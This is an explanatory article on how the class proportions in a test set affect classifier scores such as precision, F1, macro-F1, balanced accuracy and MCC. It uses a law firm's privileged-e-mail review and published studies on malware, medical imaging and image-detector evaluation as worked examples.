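# Testing decision-support classifiers on long-tailed data: natural, balanced and enriched test sets

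## What does a classifier's test score estimate?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. In decision support, a professional then decides what to do about the case. For example, a law firm may have to hand a client's e-mails to the other side in a lawsuit. Some of the e-mails are privileged, which means they contain confidential legal advice and the client may withhold them. The firm's software flags the e-mails it classes as privileged, and a lawyer opens each flagged e-mail and withholds, redacts or releases it. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the lawyer's time. Unflagged e-mails may go out unread, so a miss can reveal the client's legal advice to the other side.

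In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out that people who use a decision-support system have limited time to work through what it flags. Their examples are a doctor presented with a diagnosis and an analyst shown possible security incidents.

Before relying on such software, the firm will want to know how often it is wrong. The usual way to find out is to run it on a test set, a collection of cases whose true classes experts have established, and count the errors. The resulting score is accurate for those cases, but whether it also holds for next month's e-mails depends partly on how many cases of each class the test set contains.

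### Common and rare classes

The prevalence of a class is its share of all cases. If 1,000 of the client's 20,000 e-mails are privileged, the prevalence of privileged e-mails is 5%.

Many tools sort cases into more than two classes, which tend to be very uneven in size. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) defines a long-tailed distribution as one in which class frequencies fall off rapidly, so that a few head classes hold most of the cases and many tail classes hold few cases each. Suppose the firm also sorts the e-mails into 20 subjects. The three largest subjects hold 50%, 20% and 12% of the e-mails, and the other seventeen share the remaining 18%, about 1% each.

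Researchers define head and tail in different ways. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) defines the head as the smallest set of classes whose combined share exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the firm's three largest subjects form the head, since the first two reach only 70%. Image-recognition researchers more often count training examples. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) follows a common convention in which head classes have more than 100 training examples, medium classes 20 to 100, and tail classes fewer than 20. The two rules can give different results. If the training set grows tenfold, a class with 15 examples will have 150 and move from the tail to the head under the counting rule, although users encounter it no more often. The counting rule suits questions about learning, but shares matter more for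 questions about use. From here on, "head" and "tail" refer to shares.

### The confusion matrix

Return to the two-class problem, and suppose that the firm draws 1,000 e-mails at random as a test set. Lawyers label all of them and find 50 privileged. The software flags 78. Crossing the true class with the software's output gives a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
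|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not privileged | 38 (false positives) | 912 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate) | share of the privileged e-mails that the software flags | 40 / 50 | 80% |
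| False-positive rate | share of the other e-mails that the software wrongly flags | 38 / 950 | 4% |
| Precision | share of the flagged e-mails that are privileged | 40 / 78 | 51.3% |
| Accuracy | share of all e-mails that the software classes correctly | (40 + 912) / 1,000 | 95.2% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 38 + 10) | 62.5% |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the 40 privileged e-mails that the software flagged, and people easily confuse them. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write both as conditional probabilities. Recall is the probability that a case in the class is flagged, and precision is the probability that a flagged case belongs to the class. The client cares about recall because it determines how much privileged material is disclosed by mistake. Precision matters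 more immediately to the lawyer reviewing the flagged e-mails, nearly half of which are false alarms.

The measures also differ in which cases they use. Recall uses only the top row of the matrix and the false-positive rate only the row below it, so each draws on a single true class. The firm could add another 10,000 non-privileged e-mails to the test set without changing recall. Precision uses a column, which contains cases from both classes, so it depends on how many cases of each class are in the test set as well as on how the software classifies them. F1 also depends on these numbers because it is calculated partly from precision.

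Accuracy mixes the classes too, and the arithmetic shows how. The software handles 80% of the privileged e-mails correctly and 96% of the others. Weighting these two rates by the class shares gives

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 96% = 4% + 91.2% = 95.2%.

The privileged e-mails, which are the reason for buying the software, contribute four of the 95.2 points.

With 20 subjects instead of two classes, the matrix has 20 rows and 20 columns. An evaluator can treat each subject in turn as the class of interest and group the other nineteen together, which gives a recall, a precision and an F1 for every subject (the plain average of the twenty F1 scores is macro-F1). Recall for a subject still comes from a single row, but the false-positive rate now combines the other nineteen rows, so it depends on the mix of subjects in them. Software may well mistake accounting e-mails for tax e-mails more often than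 it mistakes catering e-mails for them, and the false-positive rate for tax will then rise with the amount of accounting mail in the pool. For long-tailed problems, the safest starting point is therefore the full matrix, with the errors in each row expressed as shares of that row.

### A sample and the population behind it

The firm's lawyers have already read the 1,000 e-mails in its test set, so the firm is interested in them mainly as stand-ins for a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that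 two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the estimate of generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty about which questions happened to be drawn.

The firm's figures are subject to the same uncertainty, but its recall is less certain than its false-positive rate because a natural sample contains few examples of a rare class. The recall of 80% is based on 50 e-mails, and the usual approximate 95% interval runs from 69% to 91%. The false-positive rate is based on 950 e-mails, and its interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%.

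A larger test set narrows these intervals but does not settle which population the score describes. Brabec and colleagues hold the distribution of cases within each class fixed and let the prevalence vary, so a single classification task corresponds to a family of populations, one for each prevalence. A test set is a sample from one of these populations. As the test set grows, its measured precision converges on the classifier's true precision at the test set's prevalence, even if the classifier will be used at a different one.

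Sometimes no single prevalence is the right one to aim for. Brabec and colleagues observe that a disease classifier may face different class shares in different places. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of software that detects malicious Android apps, found published estimates of the malicious share ranging from 6% to 18.8%. In some other security settings, such as downloads of program files, malware is the majority class.

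### Natural, balanced and enriched test sets

Suppose again that the client has 20,000 e-mails, 1,000 of them privileged, and that the firm can afford to have 1,000 labelled e-mails in its test set. It could compose the set in several ways:

| Test set | Privileged | Not privileged | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 50 | 950 | keep the class shares of the source |
| Enriched | 200 | 800 | include more rare-class cases than occur naturally |
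| Balanced | 500 | 500 | include equal numbers from each class |

"Natural" refers to the source of the test set, which may differ from the place where the classifier is used. The deployment proportions are the class shares among the cases the classifier will actually handle. A natural test set from this client's mailbox has 5% privileged e-mails, but if the next client is a company whose in-house lawyers are copied on everything, the deployment proportions will be quite different. The Android study drew its apps from AndroZoo, a public collection in which 18.8% of the apps were malicious, but deliberately set the malicious share to about 10%, its estimate for apps in the wild. The resulting set of 129,728 apps, 12,735 of them malicious, is meant to match deployment proportions, so it is not a natural sample of AndroZoo.

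Enriched test sets often arise without much deliberation. Brabec and Machlica explain that when a class is rare, researchers tend to keep all their examples of it and discard part of the majority class. Balancing a test set is more often deliberate. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) notes that visual recognition benchmarks have often used balanced evaluation, although images collected in the wild are rarely balanced across classes. An evaluator can also use several test sets with different class proportions. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) set aside a class-balanced test set for development, drew further test sets with imbalances from 1:1 to 10:1 to imitate deployment, and measured how much scores differed between the two kinds of set.

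### Resampling for training and resampling for testing

Resampling, which means discarding common cases or adding rare ones, has a different effect when applied to training data than to test data.

A classifier trained on few rare cases can do well on average while getting them wrong, so developers often even out the classes before training. One popular method, SMOTE, creates artificial rare cases. It picks a real rare case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then places a new point at random on the line between them. Training on a different mixture produces a different classifier, usually one that flags more cases. The new classifier may be better or worse, and a test on unaltered data can show which.

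Resampling a test set changes the population that the score describes but leaves the classifier unchanged. Brabec and Machlica write that discarding majority cases may be "reasonable in training but not in testing". Pendlebury and colleagues likewise argue that developers can tune the share of malware in the training data, but that the share in the test data has to match the share in the wild.

Their results for DREBIN, an Android malware detector, separate the two effects. They trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. With 10% malware in the test set, F1 was 0.58 after training on 10% malware and 0.45 after training on 90%, which is a real difference between two classifiers. They then raised the share of malware in the test set to 90%, and the second classifier's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.94, although the classifier itself had not changed.

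Applied researchers often report scores from resampled test data. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, read 110 applications of resampling in full. In 46 of them, the reported results came from test data that the researchers had resampled, so the scores do not estimate performance on the natural class distribution. The survey also found that researchers resampled the whole data set before splitting it in 46 papers, said they had resampled only the training data in 41, and gave no indication in 23.

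Resampling before the split changes the class proportions and can also leak information about test cases into training. An artificial case made by SMOTE lies between two real ones. If one of those real cases lands in the test set and the artificial case lands in the training set, the classifier has in effect seen a near copy of a test case during training. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) concludes that the resulting scores reflect the model's capacity to memorise and are poor evidence of its performance on unseen data. Correcting for class proportions afterwards does not remove this bias. Enriching a test set with real cases that the developers kept out of training changes only its class proportions.

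### Two classifiers and three views

The running example uses two imaginary classifiers. Classifier A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while classifier B has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, so neither is better on both measures. In the law firm, A would find 90 of every 100 privileged e-mails and wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 others; B would find 60 and wrongly flag 2. These rates for each class are exact, with no sampling error, and stay the same whatever the composition of the test set.

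Researchers hold three views on what the test set for such a comparison should contain. Pendlebury and colleagues want its class proportions to match those in actual use as closely as possible. Work on long-tailed recognition, including *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, commonly weights every class equally in the test, so a good score requires good performance on rare classes as well as common ones. Brabec and colleagues would choose the composition that gives the most accurate estimates of the true-positive and false-positive rates, then calculate precision for any prevalence of interest.

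In 2018 Brabec and Machlica, two of the researchers behind the last of these proposals, advised that a test set should resemble the true distribution as much as possible, ideally with no resampling. They suggested recalculating precision only when this wasn't possible. By 2020, with two other co-authors, they had made recalculation their main recommendation and argued that removing examples from a test set to reach realistic proportions can itself introduce serious error.

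## What changes when the test set is rebalanced?

Suppose a firm compares classifiers A and B on a balanced test set, but only 1% of cases in deployment will belong to the class of interest. One argument is that the test set should match the deployment proportions.

1. People who rely on a classifier need to know how many of its flags are right, how much work the flags will cause and how many cases it will miss.
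2. All three depend on the class proportions among the cases it handles, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.
3. The balanced test set has different proportions from the cases in use.

Therefore, if the firm reads these figures directly off the balanced test set, they will be wrong for its purposes.

The first two figures are needed because of what happens after a flag. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that every false alarm triggers an unnecessary action, and that staff who see too many may start to ignore the true ones. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply similar reasoning to software that warns people about deepfake impersonators during calls. They want evaluators to measure how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate calls it leaves alone, and how often its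 interventions are right at a stated prevalence of attacks.

The conclusion covers only figures read directly off the test set, not figures recalculated for other proportions as Brabec and colleagues propose.

### Precision as a function of prevalence

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the prevalence of the class, R the classifier's recall and F its false-positive rate. A randomly chosen case belongs to the class and gets a flag with probability πR. It lies outside the class and gets a flag anyway with probability (1 − π)F. Precision is the first probability as a share of all flags:

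precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the same notation, among N cases the classifier on average raises N(πR + (1 − π)F) flags and misses Nπ(1 − R) cases of the class.

For classifier A, with R = 90% and F = 5%, precision is

- at 50% prevalence, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025) = 94.7%
- at 10% prevalence, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 66.7%
- at 1% prevalence, 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%.

The number of right flags per false alarm is the ratio of cases inside the class to cases outside it, multiplied by R/F. Classifier A has an R/F of 18, so on balanced data it raises 18 right flags for each false alarm. At 1% prevalence, there are 99 cases outside the class for each one inside, so A raises 5.5 false alarms for each right flag. Classifier B has an R/F of 60 / 0.2 = 300, so at 1% prevalence it still raises three right flags for each false alarm.

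In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, 100 belong to the class. Classifier A flags 585 cases, 90 of them correctly, and misses 10. Classifier B flags about 80, 60 of them correctly, and misses 40. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, A creates about 49 hours of work and B less than seven. Whether finding 30 more cases justifies the extra 42 hours depends on the consequences of a miss, but the firm can't see this trade-off in the balanced results, where 95% of A's flags are correct.

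### Checking the formula on real data

People who use a detector's output often have no independent record of which items are real, so they can't check its precision. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had such a record. Their detector scans the price of S&P 500 futures for sudden moves, as a way of finding the times of major economic announcements, and official calendars show when the announcements really happened. They ran the same detector on three pools of time windows:

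| Pool | Windows | Windows with a real announcement | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula gives a precision of 17.7% in the inflation pool, close to the measured 18.3%. Averaging the precision in the Federal Reserve and jobs pools would give 95.5%. Huang and colleagues used the recall they had measured in the inflation pool itself, so the 17.7% was not a pure forecast. The false-positive rate of 36.1% came from a mathematical analysis of the detector. Tests on the Federal Reserve dates could not have measured that rate, because every window contained a real announcement and no false alarm was possible.

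The formula's result is accurate only if the rates used in it are, and these can change between the test and use. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) evaluates language models on detecting questionable settings in the files that automate software builds on GitHub. On its main benchmark of 855 positive and 855 negative items, a model called Jev 1.13 had a recall of 72.5%, a false-positive rate of 9.5% and a precision of 88.5%. At 10% prevalence, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 46%.

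The researchers also tested Jev on 874 items from other files, 31.5% of them positive. If recall and the false-positive rate had been the same as on the benchmark, precision would have been 77.9%, but it was 71.7%. Recall was higher on these files, but precision was lower than expected because the false-positive rate rose to 14.9%.

This is another reason to test on cases from the place of use, which reflect changes in the cases themselves as well as in their proportions. If the researchers had only discarded positive items from the benchmark until 31.5% remained, they would have expected the wrong precision.

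### When the better classifier changes

If rebalancing inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, a balanced test set would still be good enough for choosing between them. It doesn't, as the F1 scores of A and B show:

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.67 |

On balanced data, A has a much higher F1 than B. The two scores cross at a prevalence of about 8.6%, and at 1% B's is more than twice A's. The reversal comes entirely from precision, which falls sharply for A and much less for B. A firm that picks the classifier with the higher F1 on balanced data will therefore buy the one with the lower F1 in use. Brabec and colleagues show the same kind of crossing and warn that researchers could exploit it by choosing the class proportions at which their own method scores best.

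The organisers of RARE25, a competition for software that detects early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can turn into cancer) in images of the oesophagus, found that the leader on one measure changed when they reduced the share of neoplasia in the test set. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) scored the same entries on a full test set with 12% neoplasia and on repeated samples from it with about 1%. With thresholds set to find 90% of the neoplasia, the best entry's precision fell from 32.0% on the full set to 3.5% in the samples, and the team IMSY led both times. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, IMSY led on the full set but a team called UT led in the samples.

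### A tie between image detectors

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, report a larger divergence between two detectors of AI-generated images. They built an ensemble that uses a model to combine five scores per image, produced by three existing detectors, into one verdict. They compared the ensemble with its components on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 synthetic faces from StyleGAN, a 2019 image generator. The strongest component was AIDE-PROGAN, a version of one of the detectors trained on images from a similar kind of generator.

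Neither the ensemble nor AIDE-PROGAN clearly led on this balanced set. Both had an accuracy of 94.7%. The ensemble was barely ahead on F1, with 0.948 against 0.944, while AIDE-PROGAN had the higher precision and was slightly better at ranking synthetic images above real ones. Each made 106 errors, but of different kinds:

| | Ensemble | AIDE-PROGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images missed | 40 of 1,000 | 99 of 1,000 |
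| Real images wrongly flagged | 66 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |
| Precision on the balanced set | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| Calculated precision at 1% prevalence | 12.8% | 56.5% |
| Calculated F1 at 1% prevalence | 0.23 | 0.69 |

On a balanced test set, the ensemble raised 59 more false alarms than AIDE-PROGAN and missed 59 fewer synthetic images, so their accuracy was the same. If only 1% of the images were synthetic, the ensemble's extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra synthetic images it detected, because there would be 99 real images for each synthetic one.

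Singh and colleagues calculated the precision at 1% prevalence from the error rates on the balanced set and did not measure it on a stream of mostly real images. AIDE-PROGAN's figure depends on only seven false alarms. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which puts its precision between about 39% and 75%. Even the lower end is three times the ensemble's figure, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

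The images are a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues checked 250 images from each class and found that all the real ones shared one JPEG compression table and all the synthetic ones another. A program could have separated the two classes using only the file headers, and the detectors may have picked up traces of the compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the researchers could not distinguish any detector's performance from chance. Their figures are good evidence that two detectors that tie on balanced data can differ greatly at 1% prevalence, but they provide little evidence of how either detector would perform on other images.

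### Thresholds tuned on balanced data

Most classifiers give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold by trying several values on labelled data, and the best value depends on the class proportions in those data.

Suppose lowering A's threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 7%. On balanced data, F1 rises from 0.92 to 0.94. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, F1 falls from 0.26 to 0.21, because the new threshold adds 203 flags, of which only five are true positives.

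Lowering a threshold raises F1 only if the fraction of additional flags that are correct exceeds half the current F1. On balanced data, 71% of A's additional flags are correct, above the required 46%. At 1% prevalence, about 2.5% are correct, below the required 13%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* shows on 24 two-class medical imaging tasks that thresholds tuned on a balanced development set were no longer the best ones once the class proportions changed. Across all 30 tasks in the study, some with more than two classes, F1 on the balanced set differed from F1 under simulated deployment by up to 0.46.

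Class proportions probably explain little of what happened in the GitHub study, although it looks like another example. Tuning on the balanced benchmark lowered Jev's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.25 and raised its F1 from 0.80 to 0.85. On the files with 31.5% positives, the tuned threshold reduced Jev's F1 from 0.76 to 0.73, and the F1 of the other two models also fell.

*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* also reports Jev's benchmark results at a threshold of 0.3, so the effect of class proportions can be separated from that of differences between the files. If the error rates had stayed the same, 0.3 would still have beaten 0.5 at 31.5% prevalence, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.75, so most of the loss probably came from differences between the files. At 10% prevalence, the change in proportions alone would have made 0.5 the better threshold, with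 an F1 of 0.56 against 0.51.

Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion about what to fix. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of one rain-forecasting model on two samples from the same period, one representative of the weather the model would face in use and the other enriched with rainy cases. On the enriched sample, the model seemed to forecast too little rain at every intensity, but on the representative sample it forecast too much light rain. A developer who saw only the enriched results would have made the model forecast more light rain when it already forecast too much.

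### The classifier that never flags anything

The standard objection to natural proportions is that they favour a classifier that always predicts the majority class. At 1% prevalence, such a classifier, which never flags anything, is 99% accurate, so A appears worse at 95.0%. On balanced data, A's accuracy is 92.5% and the majority-class classifier's is only 50%.

In *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of software for deciding whom to test for HIV, 10.6% of the people in the test set were positive. Some models trained with artificial extra cases reached accuracies of 80% to 85% but identified only 13% to 23% of the positive people. Models trained on real cases alone identified 56% to 82% of them, with accuracies of 43% to 64%. Choosing by accuracy would have favoured the models that missed most of the infections, and labelling everyone negative would have scored higher still, at 89.4%. Brabec and Machlica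 found several published methods whose accuracy was lower than that of always predicting the majority class.

But this is a defect of accuracy, and the evaluator can cure it by using another metric on the same natural data. A program that never flags anything has a recall of zero and an F1 of zero at any prevalence. (Its precision is undefined, since it raises no flags, so precision alone would not settle the matter.)

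Trivial classifiers are still a problem on a balanced test set. A program that flags everything would be useless to a reviewer, but it has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, compared with 0.02 at 1% prevalence. In the GitHub study, two of the language models scored lower than 0.67 at their default settings, with 0.51 and 0.27.

Changing the metric does not help when the natural sample contains too few rare cases to estimate recall reliably. A sample of 1,000 cases at 1% prevalence contains about ten rare cases. If classifier A finds nine of them and classifier B finds six, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100% for A and from 26% to 88% for B, so the evaluator can't be confident that A has higher recall. At 0.1% prevalence, more than a third of such samples would contain no rare cases, so recall could not be calculated.

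Labelling enough cases for a test set with the true proportions can be impractical. Brabec and Machlica note that, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, such a test set needs about 10,000 labelled negative cases for every positive one. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* accepts extra positive cases in training, validation and test data when prevalence is around one in 1,000 or lower, because the results would otherwise be unreliable, but it still calls for the final evaluation to reflect the actual prevalence.

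## Which summary scores can be trusted when one class dominates?

The main alternatives to accuracy on imbalanced data are F1 and its averages over classes, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). All of them are calculated from the confusion matrix, so they take no account of how confident the classifier was in the class it picked. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that researchers often choose a metric without giving a reason, and that many rank systems by "macro" scores without specifying what they expect from them. The choice of metric can change a paper's findings or the ranking in a competition.

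In the table below, K is the number of classes and s is the share of cases in the largest class. The third column gives the score of a classifier that puts every case in the largest class.

| Score | Formula | Trivial classifier | Changes with class proportions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct cases / all cases | s | yes |
| F1 for one class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2s / (1 + s) for the largest class, 0 for any other | yes |
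| Micro-F1 | the same formula, with TP, FP and FN summed over all classes | s | yes |
| Macro-F1 | plain mean of the K F1 scores | 2s / (1 + s) / K | yes |
| Weighted F1 | mean of the F1 scores, weighted by class share | 2s² / (1 + s) | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | plain mean of the K recalls | 1 / K | no |
| MCC (two classes) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | undefined (0/0) | yes |

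Classifier A (recall 90%, false-positive rate 5%) and classifier B (60% and 0.2%) then score as follows, next to a classifier that never flags anything:

| Score | A at 50% | A at 1% | B at 50% | B at 1% | Never flags, 50% | Never flags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.263 | 0.749 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.925 | 0.618 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.333 | 0.497 |
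| Weighted F1 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.791 | 0.994 | 0.333 | 0.985 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MCC | 0.851 | 0.360 | 0.652 | 0.669 | undefined | undefined |

On balanced data, every score puts A ahead of B. At 1% prevalence, balanced accuracy still does, but all the others put B ahead.

### Scores that mostly describe the common class

At 1% prevalence, weighted F1, like accuracy, ranks A below the classifier that never flags anything. It weights each class's F1 by the class's share of the cases, so the largest class dominates the score and the weighting does not correct for imbalance. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with classes of 800, 150 and 50 cases and F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. Weighted F1 is 0.888, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.890, while macro-F1 is 0.707.

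Micro-F1 is no improvement on accuracy when each case has exactly one class, because the two are equal. Every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so the formula reduces to correct cases over all cases. The two scores differ when a case can have several labels, but common labels still dominate micro-F1. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that one stage of its method always predicted "earn", a common label in a collection of Reuters news stories, and had a micro-F1 of 41.6 out of 100 and a macro-F1 of 10.9. A later stage that stopped over-predicting "earn" raised macro-F1 to 38.2 but left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

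Accuracy can be uninformative even when it stays the same as the class proportions change. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 679 lung nodules, about half of them malignant. The model was right about 75% of the time on malignant and benign nodules alike, so its accuracy would be about 75% at any prevalence. But in a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, it would recall almost one person in four for further examination.

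F1 for a single class avoids this problem if that class is rare, because the formula leaves out true negatives. If the class is common, flagging every case scores even higher than on balanced data, with an F1 of 0.95 when the class makes up 90% of cases. A classifier that always predicts "violation" for the European Court of Human Rights benefits in this way. An F1 score therefore means little unless the evaluator states which class it refers to. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, the same confusion matrix gives an F1 of 0.727 for the rare class and 0.984 for the common one.

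The score from random guessing also changes with the class proportions. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists test sets for anomaly detectors in which the share of anomalies ranges from 0.19% to 90%. Flagging cases by coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.64 when 90% of the cases are anomalies and 0.09 when 5% are. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than guessing on the first test set and much better than guessing on the second.

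### The price of a score that stays constant

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class. With two classes, this is the average of the positive class's recall and one minus the false-positive rate. The score does not change with class proportions because each recall is calculated only from examples of one class, which form a single row of the confusion matrix. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for evaluating language models that judge the output of other models, mainly for this reason.

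The drawback of balanced accuracy is that it gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of false-positive rate, however many cases each represents. Among 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, a point of recall is one case and a point of false-positive rate is 99 false alarms, so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. At 50% prevalence, one miss counts as much as one false alarm. In general, at prevalence π, one miss counts as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms.

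Balanced accuracy favours A at 1% prevalence because it counts one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms. A finds 30 more cases than B and raises about 475 more false alarms, or 16 per extra case found. That makes A the better choice if a miss really is as bad as 99 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as five. The confusion matrix does not show how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Hermary and colleagues note that researchers in anomaly detection generally avoid balanced scores because these scores do not reflect the class distribution in operation.

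### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted classes when both are coded as 0 and 1. A perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. *SoftMCC* (2026) lists several studies that promote MCC as more informative than accuracy, F1 or balanced accuracy for imbalanced problems.

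MCC has an advantage over F1 because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and doesn't change when the two class labels are swapped. Baygin and colleagues hold the counts at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives and vary the number of true negatives. F1 stays at 0.90, while MCC rises from −0.10 with no true negatives, when the classifier is wrong about every negative case, to 0.90 with 10,000.

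Treating the classes alike does not make MCC independent of their proportions, though. If q is the share of all cases that the classifier flags, the formula becomes

MCC = (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))).

MCC depends on prevalence both directly and through q. With recall fixed at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, it falls from 0.70 at 50% prevalence to 0.07 at 0.1%. B's MCC scores of 0.65 and 0.67 look stable only because of the two prevalences in the table; its MCC is 0.75 at 10% prevalence and 0.37 at 0.1%. The MCC ranking of A and B also reverses at just under 10% prevalence, close to the 8.6% at which their F1 scores cross.

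### Why macro-F1 falls as classes become uneven

Many researchers treat macro-F1 as a remedy for imbalance. *Photonic Quantum-Accelerated Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as "mitigating all potential imbalances in training and test datasets". *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of classifiers for software requirements, reports only macro-F1 in the main paper, arguing that it treats all classes equally and is more reliable on imbalanced data.

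Macro-F1 does give every class the same weight in the average. But each F1 score contains a precision, and precision depends on how many cases of the other classes are in the test set. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% in each of three classes and splits its errors evenly between the other two. On a natural test set of 1,000 cases with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the confusion matrix is:

| True class | Put in X | Put in Y | Put in Z | Total |
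|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 720 | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| Y | 9 | 72 | 9 | 90 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 730 | 163 | 107 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds eight of the ten Z cases, but it also labels 90 X cases and nine Y cases as Z, so its precision for Z is 8/107, or 7.5%. The F1 scores are 0.88 for X, 0.57 for Y and 0.14 for Z, with a mean of 0.53. On a balanced test set, the classifier would mistake each class for each of the others equally often, so every precision and every F1 would be 0.80.

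| Score | Balanced test set | Natural test set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| MCC (multi-class version) | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The lower macro-F1 on natural data reflects a real problem, since more than nine in ten of the cases classified as Z do not belong there. Neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy reveals this. It would be a mistake to measure a macro-F1 of 0.80 on balanced data and expect the same in use.

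Macro-F1 does give trivial classifiers low scores. Putting every case in X gives a macro-F1 of 0.32 on the natural test set. *ARFBench* (2026), a test of questions about software incidents, uses macro-F1 alongside accuracy because exploiting the most frequent answer cannot score more than one divided by the number of classes. Weighted F1 has no such limit. The classifier that always answers X has a weighted F1 of 0.853, slightly above the 0.848 of the classifier that finds 80% of every class.

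Comparisons between data sets need more care. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) compares models on seven prediction tasks from emergency departments and intensive care, using macro-F1 on test sets that keep the natural class shares. It also examines how performance declines as imbalance increases. As the three-class example shows, we should expect some decline even if a classifier's recall and pattern of errors stay the same. Comparing models on the same task avoids this problem because they all face the same class proportions.

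### Two formulas called macro-F1

The name "macro F1" is also used for two different formulas. The usual one calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) instead averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the three-class example, this gives 0.62 on the natural test set, compared with 0.53 from the usual formula.

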